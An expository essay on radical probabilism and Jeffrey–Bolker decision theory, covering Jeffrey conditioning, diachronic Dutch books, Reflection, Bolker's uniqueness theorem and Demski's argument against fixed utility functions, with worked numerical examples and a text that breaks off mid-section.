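# Revising utility functions in radical probabilism, and whether it is coherent

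## Utility, coherence and radical probabilism about belief

Radical probabilism is a theory of rational belief that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) developed from the 1950s onward. Its central claim is that a rational person may change how strongly she believes something without having learned any fact for certain. Much of the Bayesian tradition, which treats belief as a matter of degree and learning as a calculation with probabilities, holds instead that every rational change of mind begins with evidence the thinker accepts as certain. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agency, has extended Jeffrey's idea from beliefs to values. On his view, an agent's choices need not rest on a fixed scale of values, and the agent may revise its evaluations much as it revises its beliefs. Whether it can do so coherently depends on the requirements for coherence, which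 are clearest in the case of belief.

### Credences, utilities and choice

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility function assigns each complete outcome, also called a world, a number representing how much the agent values it. To calculate the expected utility of an act, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's credence that it will follow, then add up the products.

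A grower can pick her grapes today or leave them for another week. Picking today gives her a decent crop, worth 60 to her. Waiting gives her an excellent crop, worth 100, if the weather stays dry, and a spoiled one, worth 10, if it rains. Her credence in rain is 0.3, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, and she waits. If a forecast raised her credence in rain to 0.6, the expected utility of waiting would fall to 46, and she would pick today. She would also pick today if her credence stayed at 0.3 but she came to care less about excellent grapes, so that an excellent crop was worth 80 to her, because the expected utility of waiting would then be 59. An onlooker who sees only that she picked cannot tell whether her beliefs or her values changed.

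Decision theorists cannot measure an agent's utilities directly, so they infer them from her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem for doing this in the 1940s. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries, meaning gambles with stated chances over outcomes, and her ranking meets four conditions. It is complete, so it covers every pair of lotteries. It is transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. It is continuous, which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. It is independent, so mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion does not change their order. Then there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

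The theorem fixes this function only up to a positive linear transformation. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Double the grower's utilities and add 5, and picking stands at 125 and waiting at 151, in the same order as before. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, though ratios between differences are not. The theorem also concerns a ranking at one moment, and it does not follow that the agent will have, or ought to have, the same ranking tomorrow. (Jeffrey's own decision theory attaches value to propositions in general, and not only to complete outcomes.)

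### Coherence at one time and across time

An agent is synchronically coherent if her attitudes at one time are consistent with each other, and diachronically coherent if her attitudes at different times are. Philosophers usually test for both with bets. They treat the agent's credence in a proposition as the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together are certain to lose her money. Money pumps test preferences in a similar way. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap around the circle, and end up with what she started with, minus three cents.

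Few people meet a bookmaker this cunning, and a sensible person might decline to bet. Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), replied that such worries apply to the betting story but not to the logic behind it. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values a sure dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. The fault is in valuing the same dollar two ways, whether or not a bookmaker exploits it.

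### Conditioning with and without certainty

Bayesian conditioning is the classical rule for learning. On becoming certain of E, the agent replaces each old credence P₀(X) by her old credence in X given E:

P₁(X) = P₀(X given E) = P₀(X and E) / P₀(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* illustrates the rule with a die. Someone who gives each face a credence of 1/6 learns that the die landed on one or two. She should now give each of those faces 1/2. If she moves to 1/3 and 2/3, her new credences still obey the laws of probability, but she has favoured one face over the other without reason.

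Jeffrey called the view that every rational change of belief has this form dogmatic probabilism. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) sets out its assumptions. An agent has different credences at different times, and at any one time they obey the probability laws. Jeffrey accepted both assumptions. The dogmatic probabilist adds that only observations give reasons for changing a credence, that the agent gives each observation credence 1, and that credences conditional on the observed proposition do not change, a condition called rigidity. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, the classical picture leaves no room for doubt about the evidence. It treats the agent's cognitive system as perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, so that she always updates on E when E is true and never when it is false.

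Jeffrey thought that ordinary perception was nothing like this. Suppose someone looks at a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. Demski uses a dialogue to look for something she learned for certain. That she looked at a cloth is only very probable. That she had some experience may be certain, but it does not explain why her confidence rose to 80% rather than 20%. The photons on her retina would explain more, but she has no detailed knowledge of them or of the state of her rods and cones, and the optic nerve is a noisy channel. A determined Bayesian can still insist that certain evidence exists somewhere below awareness, but Jeffrey held that a theory of rational belief need not assume this.

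His replacement rule starts from the changed credence itself. Suppose the agent's credence in E moves, for whatever reason, to some value c, while her credences conditional on E and on not-E stay fixed. Then the laws of probability settle everything else:

P₁(X) = c × P₀(X given E) + (1 − c) × P₀(X given not-E)

This is Jeffrey conditioning, or probability kinematics. It gives a weighted average of the results of Bayesian conditioning on E and on not-E, and it reduces to Bayesian conditioning when c is 1. The rule extends to any partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities (the cells) that together cover every case.

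An example of Demski's shows an odd feature of the rule. An agent regards two propositions, A and B, as somewhat correlated. She uses Jeffrey conditioning to move her credence in B to 60%, and then uses it again to move her credence in A to 60%. The last column gives the result when A moves first, which follows from the symmetry of the starting point.

| | Start | B to 60% | Then A to 60% | A first, then B |
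|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 36% | 41.54% | 41.54% |
| B only | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18.46% |
| A only | 20% | 16% | 18.46% | 20% |
| Neither | 30% | 24% | 20% | 20% |

In the first step she multiplies both B cells by 1.2 and the other two by 0.8. Because A and B are correlated, this raises A from 50% to 52%. Moving A to 60% is then a smaller change than it would have been at the start, and it raises B to 61.54%. In the reverse order, the same two instructions leave her with different beliefs, with B at 60% and A at 61.54%.

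Jeffrey considered this a defect in how the rule describes its input, and he came to prefer describing the input as the strength of the evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended the same method under the name "virtual evidence". The agent says how strongly the experience favours B, here by 3 to 2, rather than what the final credence in B should be. The agent then multiplies the cells by those factors and rescales them to sum to 100%. Doing this for B and then for A gives about 43% for the cell where both are true and 19% for each of the others. The reverse order gives the same result, since multiplication does not depend on order. This format also separates what the experience added from what the agent thought before. A final credence mixes the two, so people who have the same experience should not in general finish with the same credence.

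### Rigidity and fluid updates

Both rules of conditioning depend on rigidity. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey wrote that conditioning on a proposition is the right update if and only if the agent now fully believes it and its relevance to every other proposition is unchanged. The first condition is easier to check than the second, since a proposition's relevance can change during the same episode in which the agent learns.

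Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, identified a situation in which rigidity does follow. Suppose that tomorrow an experience will shift an agent's credence in p, that the day after she will learn whether p is true, and that over the two days she gets information about nothing else. Today she gives q a credence of 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if it is false. The day after tomorrow her credence in q will therefore be 0.9 or 0.2, and to be coherent, her credence in q tomorrow must be the average of these two values, weighted by her credences in p and not-p. If her credence in p is then 0.6, her credence in q has to be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is Jeffrey conditioning. This argument for Jeffrey's rule fails without the assumption that she gets no other information, just as the case for Bayesian conditioning fails if the agent learned anything besides the truth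 of p.

Philosophers have described several ways the clause can fail. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that a change of belief can itself give an agent grounds for changing a conditional belief, and that a change in conditional belief can be basic, with no factual information from which it could be derived. He concludes that the conditioning rules are tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that a non-rigid update is preferable when people learn that E is true and at the same time change their view of what makes it true, and he generalises Jeffrey's rule to cover such cases.

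Demski calls a non-rigid change that the agent could not plan in advance a fluid update. He contrasts this with a plan such as "If a UFO landed in my yard, I would believe I was hallucinating." A person who imagines seeing a convincing proof that P = NP (an open conjecture in computer science that most specialists expect to be false) may have no such plan, and would have to see the proof and think. Demski takes fluid updates seriously because of logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not yet finished a calculation. Such a reasoner can improve her beliefs by thinking for longer, without any new observation, and she cannot say beforehand where the thinking will lead. Demski notes with some surprise that Jeffrey reached the same view without this motive.

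In a formal sense, rigidity never fails when there are finitely many possibilities. Skyrms and Demski both observe that any change of credence then counts as Jeffrey conditioning on the finest partition, whose cells are the individual possibilities. But the rule gives the agent guidance only when they can identify a coarser partition, such as red or not red, and say that the experience bore on nothing else.

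### What a bookmaker can exploit

A well-known Dutch book against agents who do not condition might seem to rule out fluid updates. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.6 in X given E, but plans to lower her credence in X to 0.4 if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells her a $1 ticket on X for 60 cents, refundable if E is false. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if E is true. Both prices are fair by her credences. If E is false, she gets the refund and loses 10 cents on the second ticket. If E is true, he buys the first ticket back at her new price of 40 cents, so she loses 20 cents on it and gains 10 on the second, which again leaves her down 10 cents.

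The bookmaker had to choose his side of the bet at the beginning. If her credence in X had risen to 0.8 instead of falling to 0.4, the same trades would have left her ahead. So the argument, as Demski stresses, counts only against a known plan that departs from conditioning. A bookmaker who can foresee her updates when she cannot will win money from her, but he would be trading on private information, and losing to a better-informed bettor does not make her incoherent. If the agent can also be less than certain of her evidence, the argument shows only that she must update rigidly if she knows how she will update.

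This Dutch book does not apply to unplanned updates, but others do constrain them. Skyrms derives the constraints from arbitrage, riskless profit in a market. Suppose that apples cost $1 and oranges $3 today, and that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader sells one orange for delivery tomorrow, buys two apples with part of the proceeds and keeps the remaining dollar. At worst, she has to sell one apple tomorrow to buy the orange she owes, and she still has the other apple. A trader can make this kind of profit whenever no mixture of tomorrow's possible price lists, with weights of zero or more, yields today's list. If the goods are tickets on propositions instead of fruit, their prices are credences. The ordinary Dutch book for credences at a single time is then the special case in which everyone learns the truth tomorrow and each ticket is worth $1 or nothing.

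Now let people trade in tickets on tomorrow's credences. One ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in X is r and X is true. Another pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in X is r, whether or not X is true. If tomorrow's credence turns out to be something else, both are worthless. If it turns out to be r, the first is worth r dollars and the second is worth $1. The first price is thus r times the second in every case, and today's prices must stand in the same ratio, which gives

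P₀(X given that P₁(X) = r) = r

whenever the agent gives the condition a positive credence. This is Reflection, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. An agent who satisfies it defers to her future self: if she knew what she was going to think, she would think it already.

Averaging over the possible values of tomorrow's credence gives a weaker condition, that today's credence should equal today's expectation of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Demski gives a direct betting argument for it. Suppose an agent's credence in X is 0.7, but she expects it to be 0.5 tomorrow on average. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on X for 70 cents. He also pays her 50 cents for a promise to pay him tomorrow, in dollars, whatever her credence in X then is. Tomorrow she pays him that sum, and he uses it to buy back the ticket. She loses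 20 cents whatever her new credence is. The bookmaker needs to know only the average she expects, so the condition applies even to an agent who has no idea how she will change her mind. Demski adds a companion condition but warns that it may need further assumptions. If an agent is certain to find out whether E is true, her credence in X after learning E should on average equal her present credence in X given E. Under these conditions, fluid updates may depart from Bayes's rule, but the agent can't predict in which direction.

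Jeffrey conditioning is less central than it first seemed. Skyrms points out that an agent can keep all her conditional credences fixed and still be open to a sure loss. This happens, for example, if her credence in p is 0.5 today and can only be 0.7 or 0.9 tomorrow.

Reflection is more contestable than the mathematics suggests. Suppose the agent knows she is about to be given a drug that will make her confident she can fly. She should not become confident now. Yet the tickets above would guarantee her a loss if she kept trading at her own prices after the drug took effect. The betting argument therefore assumes that she will honour tomorrow's credences as prices, however they came about. Demski's answer is that a radical probabilist trusts the outcome of her own good reasoning, not just any later state, and a pill that rewrites her beliefs interrupts that reasoning. He concedes that people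 can seldom specify which processes they trust. He also regards strict Reflection as slightly too strong even for undisturbed reasoners. He cites Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, whose theory of logical induction (a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them) has a weaker version instead.

An agent whose credence in a proposition swings up and down forever seems irrational, even if no single swing is. Demski's argument for convergence uses a bookmaker who bets on the proposition whenever her credence is low and charges a small fee to cancel the bet whenever it is high. If the swings never stop, the bookmaker collects fees forever. This is not strictly a Dutch book, because her credence could settle at a low value and leave the bookmaker with a bet that may lose. Logical induction permits bookmakers to run that risk, so the argument succeeds there.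 Skyrms instead argues that if the agent faces countably many bets, coherence makes her credences a martingale of the kind to which a standard convergence theorem applies. Followers of Bruno de Finetti prefer to allow only finitely many bets at a time, and for them Skyrms cites Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002), which recovers a version of the result under that restriction.

These two arguments reach slightly different conclusions. By the convergence theorem, an agent assigns probability 1 to her credences eventually settling. Demski wants a stronger guarantee, which he argues classical Bayesians cannot provide. His example is an agent who is certain that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, with equal credence in each, when in fact the coin is fair. The count of heads minus tails returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, her credences return to 1/2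 and 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, so they never settle. But she gave zero credence to the coin being fair, and she also assigned probability zero to her credences never settling, so the theorem still holds for her. Radical probabilism generalises the Bayesian view, so it cannot by itself provide a guarantee that the Bayesian view lacks. Demski's extra guarantee comes from the more permissive rule about which bookmakers count.

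Another question is whether different people's credences converge. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes a game in which a sceptic bets against two forecasters. The sceptic has a strategy that discredits at least one of them if their opinions don't converge. The result extends to Jeffrey's setting, where no evidence is certain.

### From beliefs to values

One may still wonder whether such a permissive theory is a theory of rationality. Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, considers two challenges: that Jeffrey cannot consistently regard probabilities as subjective and some probability judgements as better than others, and that decision theory, as Jeffrey conceived it, has no normative import. Zynda examines Jeffrey's idea that coherence is a kind of consistency, and argues that the view can meet both challenges. The betting results suggest how such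 a defence might go. An agent who defers to her considered future opinion but not to her drugged one already ranks some judgements above others, and needs only her own credences to do so. The normative force is also modest and internal, because the agent herself counts a sure loss as a loss.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to values. Bradley applies his account of belief change to changes in preference, and Demski ends his essay by recommending that people be less "realist" about their own utility functions and trust the reasoning that refines their values as they trust the reasoning that refines their beliefs. But the arguments about belief rely on tickets that someone can eventually cash. The grower's credence in rain has to cohere with her later credences because it will either rain or not. When the value she puts on an excellent crop falls from 100 to 80, no later event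 shows which figure was right. Even comparing the two figures is doubtful, because her preferences fix a utility function only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. This leaves open what, if anything, would make such a change incoherent.

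## Desirability of propositions in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The number the grower gives to an excellent crop already depends on what she expects to happen after the harvest, such as whether she will find a buyer for the grapes and whether the wine will keep. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes this point with an example from Leonard Savage, whose 1954 decision theory separates acts from their final outcomes. One of Savage's outcomes is a refreshing swim with friends. But how much a swimmer values the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how much she minds cramp depends on how likely she thinks it is to make her drown. In everyday problems people can usually treat some result as final. Broome takes seriously the objection that nobody can draw this line in principle, although he allows that complete possible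 worlds might qualify as outcomes.

Jeffrey's own decision theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attaches credence and value to the same objects, propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". A proposition's desirability, V, is the value an agent gives to its being true, and it measures how welcome the news would be. In Joyce's version (*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, 2000), an agent prefers X to Y if, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, and the theory usually carries both names.

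### How desirabilities combine

One rule governs desirabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of a disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. Schwarz explains the rule in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose someone gives Alder a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 8, Buckeye 0.2 and 2, and Cedar 0.4 and −9. The news that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye then has a desirability of (0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.6 = 6. If she thought Buckeye twice as likely as Alder, the same news would have a desirability of 4, even though the desirability of each park would be unchanged.

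The desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" cannot be the sum of the two parks' desirabilities, since learning that it will be one of two good parks cannot be better news than learning that it will be the better one. Weighting the desirabilities by plain credences also fails. If she were 97% sure of Cedar, with credences of 0.02 in Alder and 0.01 in Buckeye, the weighted sum would be 0.18, lower than the desirability of either park. The averaging rule still gives 6, because being unlikely does not make the news less good.

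She already knows that the picnic will be in one of the three parks. That proposition has a desirability of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−9) = 0, and so does any tautology, which is not news to her either. By a common convention, theorists set the desirability of a tautology at 0 for every agent, so that positive numbers stand for welcome news and negative ones for unwelcome news. Oddly, this means that once she is certain the picnic will be in Alder Park, the desirability of that proposition drops from 8 to 0 because it is no longer news, though she likes the park as much as ever. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reports Jeffrey's answer to critics of this feature. Jeffrey distinguished the agent's desirabilities before she became certain from those she has afterwards, and pointed out that the tautology may have a different value in each.

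Good news is not always something one ought to bring about. Suppose twins who think alike each choose to act nice or nasty. If both act nice, they get 5 each, and if both act nasty, they get 1 each. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. One twin is 90% sure that the other will choose as she does. For her, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet acting nasty gets her more whatever the other twin does, and her choice has no influence on the other's. Causal decision theorists conclude that Jeffrey's theory confuses evidence with causes. Broome grants that this may be a sound objection to a theory of decision, but not to a theory of valuation, because it would be better for her if she acted nice, and she would rightly be pleased to learn that she was going to. Joyce rejects the theory as a guide to choice but keeps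 it as an account of rational belief and desire. Whether an agent's values can change coherently is a question about valuation, so the objection matters little here.

### The axioms, and why there need be no worlds

Bolker's axioms apply only to the agent's ranking of propositions. She must be able to compare any two propositions other than the contradiction, which is not ranked, and her comparisons must be transitive. The ranking must also be continuous, which means roughly that if a sequence of ever stronger or ever weaker propositions converges to A, their positions in the ranking converge to A's position.

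The averaging axiom is the rule above without the numbers. If A and B are incompatible and an agent prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent among all three. This is much weaker than the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers mixtures of outcomes at any odds. To apply that condition, an agent has to rank gambles like "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads", even though a coin toss can't determine the weather. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a recent comparison of the two approaches, gives a more extreme example in which rain brings nuclear war and dry weather brings an alien attack. In Jeffrey's theory, the parts of a disjunction keep the relative probabilities the agent already gives them, so she never has to consider gambles she thinks are impossible.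 Jeffrey regarded this as the theory's main advantage.

The averaging axiom also excludes propositions with zero credence. If P(B) were 0, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, rather than strictly between A and B in desirability. Bolker replies that an agent can leave such propositions out.

The point of the impartiality axiom is harder to see. Suppose that A and B are incompatible and both have a desirability of 6, and that C, which is incompatible with both, has a desirability of 0 and a credence of 0.2. If A has a credence of 0.2, then "A or C" has a desirability of 3. If B has a credence of 0.4, then "B or C" has a desirability of 4. The agent prefers the second disjunction because B is more probable than A, and she would be indifferent only if the two were equally probable. Her preferences between such disjunctions therefore test whether A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires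 the result to be the same for every such C that is not equal in desirability to A and B. Broome concedes that this explanation presupposes the averaging rule that the axioms are meant to support, and adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same fault.

The remaining assumptions are that the collection of propositions is complete and atomless. It is complete if it contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible members. It is atomless if every proposition except the contradiction follows from some stronger one that is also not the contradiction. For example, the swim divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it, swimming with cramp divides according to whether she drowns, and so on without end. A complete world would be a proposition that could not be divided further, so the collection contains none.

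Broome's mathematical model helps here. Take the line from 0 to 1, let propositions be regions of the line with some length, and treat two regions as the same if they differ by a set of length zero. A single point has no length, so no proposition corresponds to it. One can still picture the points as worlds and give each a utility. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, begins with just such a function and defines the desirability of a region as the function's average over it. But if someone changed the utility of one point, or of a million points, every desirability would stay the same. The axioms therefore permit a utility function on worlds without requiring the agent to have any attitude to a world. (Demski's proposal about utility functions makes use of this.)

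If a ranking satisfies all the axioms, then by Bolker's existence theorem there are two quantities, P and Q, that add up over incompatible propositions. P is a probability, while Q can be negative. The agent prefers A to B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B). This ratio is the desirability V, so Q is P times V. The theorem requires impartiality. Bolker first studied averaging in the hope of proving theorems relevant to quantum mechanics, and he found that rankings satisfying only averaging and continuity form a much wider class, most of which have no such representation.

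### What a ranking leaves open

A ranking of gambles determines a utility function up to its zero and unit. A ranking of propositions determines less. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, if P and V represent a ranking, so do

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

provided that the four constants meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, so that better propositions still get higher numbers. The quantity cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X, so that no credence is zero or negative. And it must equal 1 for the tautology, so that credences still add up to 1. Nothing outside this family represents the same ranking. When c is 0, d must be 1, credences stay as they were, and only the zero and unit of desirability change. Any other value of c changes the credences as well.

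In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski illustrates why this works with a picture based on an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. Each proposition is an arrow that goes P to the right and Q upwards, so its slope is its desirability. The arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B, so its slope lies between theirs. Rotating the whole picture a little changes all the slopes but keeps their order, as long as no arrow passes the vertical. It also changes the horizontal distances, which are the credences.

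Suppose the grower gives a dry week and a wet week a credence of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. For a dry week, cV + d is 1.5, so its credence becomes 0.75 and its desirability 1/1.5 = 2/3. For a wet week, cV + d is 0.5, so its credence becomes 0.25 and its desirability −2. The tautology still has a desirability of 0, since 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. The original description has her thinking the two equally likely and welcoming a dry week as much as she would regret a wet one, while the new one has her thinking a dry week three times as likely as a wet one and regretting a wet week three times as much as she would welcome a dry one. Both descriptions fit all her preferences, provided that every proposition had a desirability above −2 on the original scale.

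Setting b to 0.5 instead gives the same new credences but returns the desirability of a dry week to 1 and that of a wet week to −1. So if she cares only about whether the week is dry or wet, her credence in a dry week could rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in her values or in her preferences between propositions.

When preferences do change, the cause can be equally hard to identify. Suppose the week will be dry, showery or stormy, and nothing else matters to the grower. On Monday her credences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and her desirabilities are 1, 0 and −1, so news of showers would leave her neither pleased nor sorry. By Tuesday she would be sorry to hear it. The table gives two explanations.

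| News | Monday: P, V | Tuesday, if her beliefs changed: P, V | Tuesday, if her values changed: P, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.3, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0.3, 1 |
| Dry or showers | 0.7, 0.43 | 5/6, 0.60 | 0.7, 0.43 |
| Dry or storms | 0.6, 0 | 2/3, 0.50 | 0.6, 0.33 |
| No news | 1, 0 | 1, 0.33 | 1, 0.20 |
| Showers | 0.4, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Showers or storms | 0.7, −0.43 | 1/2, −0.33 | 0.7, −0.14 |
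| Storms | 0.3, −1 | 1/6, −1 | 0.3, −0.33 |

She may have seen a better forecast and still care about the weather as she did before, or her credences may be unchanged and she now minds storms only a third as much. The table drops the convention that the tautology is always at 0, so that the numbers for dry weeks and showers stay the same. She ranks the seven items in the same order on Tuesday under both explanations, and the rankings also agree on every finer proposition, such as "dry, or else showers and the coin lands heads". The formula with a = 0.6, b = 0, c = −0.6 and d = 1.2 turns the second column into the third. An observer who knew all her preferences on both days could tell that something had changed, but not whether it was a belief or a value.

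Some of the permitted descriptions are hard to believe. In Demski's example, a traveller must take the left or the right path and thinks two worlds equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She thinks her choice of path has no bearing on which world she is in. If one turns the arrows by 30 degrees, she still prefers the left path, but taking it now counts as evidence that she is in the world with the swamp. Demski accepts this as a counterintuitive consequence of the axioms. One could also conclude that the traveller's preferences do not capture everything about what she believes.

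### Telling belief from value

The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. For any c other than 0, cV(X) + d would then be negative for some proposition, so c must be 0 and the credences are fixed. But this requires an agent for whom things can always be better and always be worse, without limit. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons against such preferences, and cites the St Petersburg paradox. It concerns a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

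Broome replies that nobody can construct this gamble in Jeffrey's theory, because propositions already have their own probabilities. That seems right as far as it goes, but it restricts the agent's credences. Because the averaging axiom excludes infinite values of Q, her credence in extreme prospects must shrink fast enough to keep every sum finite. Broome worries instead that nobody has explained what unbounded preferences are like. They cannot have a best or worst proposition, but some bounded preferences also lack both. Jeffrey found an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome calls intuitively opaque. The condition is not a matter of strong feeling either, since a suitable choice of constants turns any V that is unbounded in only one direction into a bounded one.

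Another remedy, from Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), is to have the agent also rank conditional prospects such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". With suitable axioms, preferences over this larger collection fix credences completely, and desirabilities up to a linear transformation. But Bradley has to give up the assumption that conditionals obey ordinary Boolean logic, and the agent has to have many more preferences. Joyce has a similar complaint about Savage's theory and its relatives, which also claim unique credences but need a rich supply of prospects that offset one another's good and bad features. One of these theories requires, in effect, an act that would leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Even a unique probability may not settle what the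 agent's credences are. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* cites Zynda's (2000) observation that preferences that fit expected utility with probabilistic credences also fit some other rule with credences that are not probabilities.

Joyce gives the agent a second ranking, of propositions by how confident she is in them, instead of trying to extract her beliefs from her preferences. The axioms for this ranking are due to Bruno de Finetti and C. Villegas. The ranking must be complete and transitive, with the tautology above the contradiction. If a proposition is incompatible with both X and Y, disjoining it with each must not change how they compare. There is also a continuity condition and one that excludes smallest propositions. Together, these axioms ensure that exactly one probability function represents the ranking. A further principle, Coherence, connects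 the two rankings by requiring her to be more confident in X than in Y if every probability function that fits her preferences makes X more likely than Y. Credences are then unique, and desirabilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

Joyce gives up the programme of Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, who hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational preference. He argues that the programme fails within Jeffrey's theory anyway. If an agent's preferences are bounded, they don't determine how she compares some pairs of propositions in likelihood. Her beliefs about those pairs could violate the probability laws while she still satisfied the preference axioms and Coherence. One could rule this out by saying that she has only the beliefs her preferences require. But then a person with mild desires could not compare the likelihood of something very good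 with that of something very bad, though she could if her desires were stronger. Joyce finds this absurd, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

The argument is persuasive, but an observer still needs some way to learn the agent's confidence other than from her preferences. In the grower's case, it would be enough to ask whether she now thinks a dry week more likely than a showery one. She would say yes if her beliefs had changed and no if her values had. Suppose she still thinks a dry week less likely. Then her values changed, and the gap in desirability between dry and showery, which used to equal the gap between showery and stormy, is now three times that gap. But desirabilities of 3, 0 and −1 would fit this just as well as 1, 0 and −1/3, so her answer does not show whether she came to care less about storms or more about dry weather.

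## The proposal that no utility function is fixed

On the usual picture, the grower's preferences follow from her credences and her utility function, and there is a fact about which of these changed on Tuesday, even if nobody can discover it. Demski thinks a theory of rational choice can do without the utility function. His essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that an agent can evaluate propositions coherently without first evaluating worlds. *Radical Probabilism*, published later that year, adds that the agent's evaluations may keep changing as she thinks. He regards the first essay as conservative because it keeps the Bayesian theory of expected utility and rejects only one interpretation of it.

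### Reductive utility

Demski calls that interpretation reductive utility. On this view, worlds are physical configurations of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer program could calculate. Demski had heard people defend the view in conversation but had never seen it set out in full, and he admits that he may be attacking a straw man.

The claim about worlds begins with some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. Certain statements about this stuff, for example about the positions and momenta of particles, are logically independent of one another and together settle everything else. A world is one way of settling them all, and beliefs are, more or less, about which world is actual. Demski prefers to start from the agent. Her beliefs are about whatever she can think about, and she infers both chairs and quarks from her experience. The grower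 had opinions about rain before she had heard of particles, and when she learned about particles she could add them to her picture of things without revising the rest. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory suits this approach because it needs no worlds. (Its axioms in fact exclude them, though Demski doubts that Jeffrey himself was committed to that.)

If utility is a function of worlds, as the second claim holds, an agent can care about things she will never observe, such as what happens to her vineyard after her death. But she cannot remain uncertain about value once the physical facts are settled. If she cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a rule for detecting beauty in an arrangement of particles. Jeffrey's theory requires no such rule. Her desirabilities must obey the averaging rule, but she does not have to derive them from anything more basic. Demski finds it hard to believe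 that human beings have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

The argument for requiring computability is that an agent has to use her utility function, and she can't use what she can't calculate. One reader of the essay thought this was weak, because a general tries to raise his side's chance of winning a war without calculating that chance, and people pick up a $100 bill without working out what they will spend it on. Demski replied that agents have to learn such shortcuts from somewhere. A program that plays Go learns to judge unfinished positions from the results of finished games, so at some point it must be able to determine who won. Demski's own objection to requiring computability is that it rules out some preferences that seem ordinary.

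### The button that can always wait

A utility function is computable in the relevant sense if some program can approximate it to within any margin of error. The program receives the margin and a world, written as an endless string of zeros and ones. After finitely many steps it must print a number within that margin of the world's utility and stop. By then it has read only finitely many digits, so the utility must be within the margin of the printed number whatever the unread digits are.

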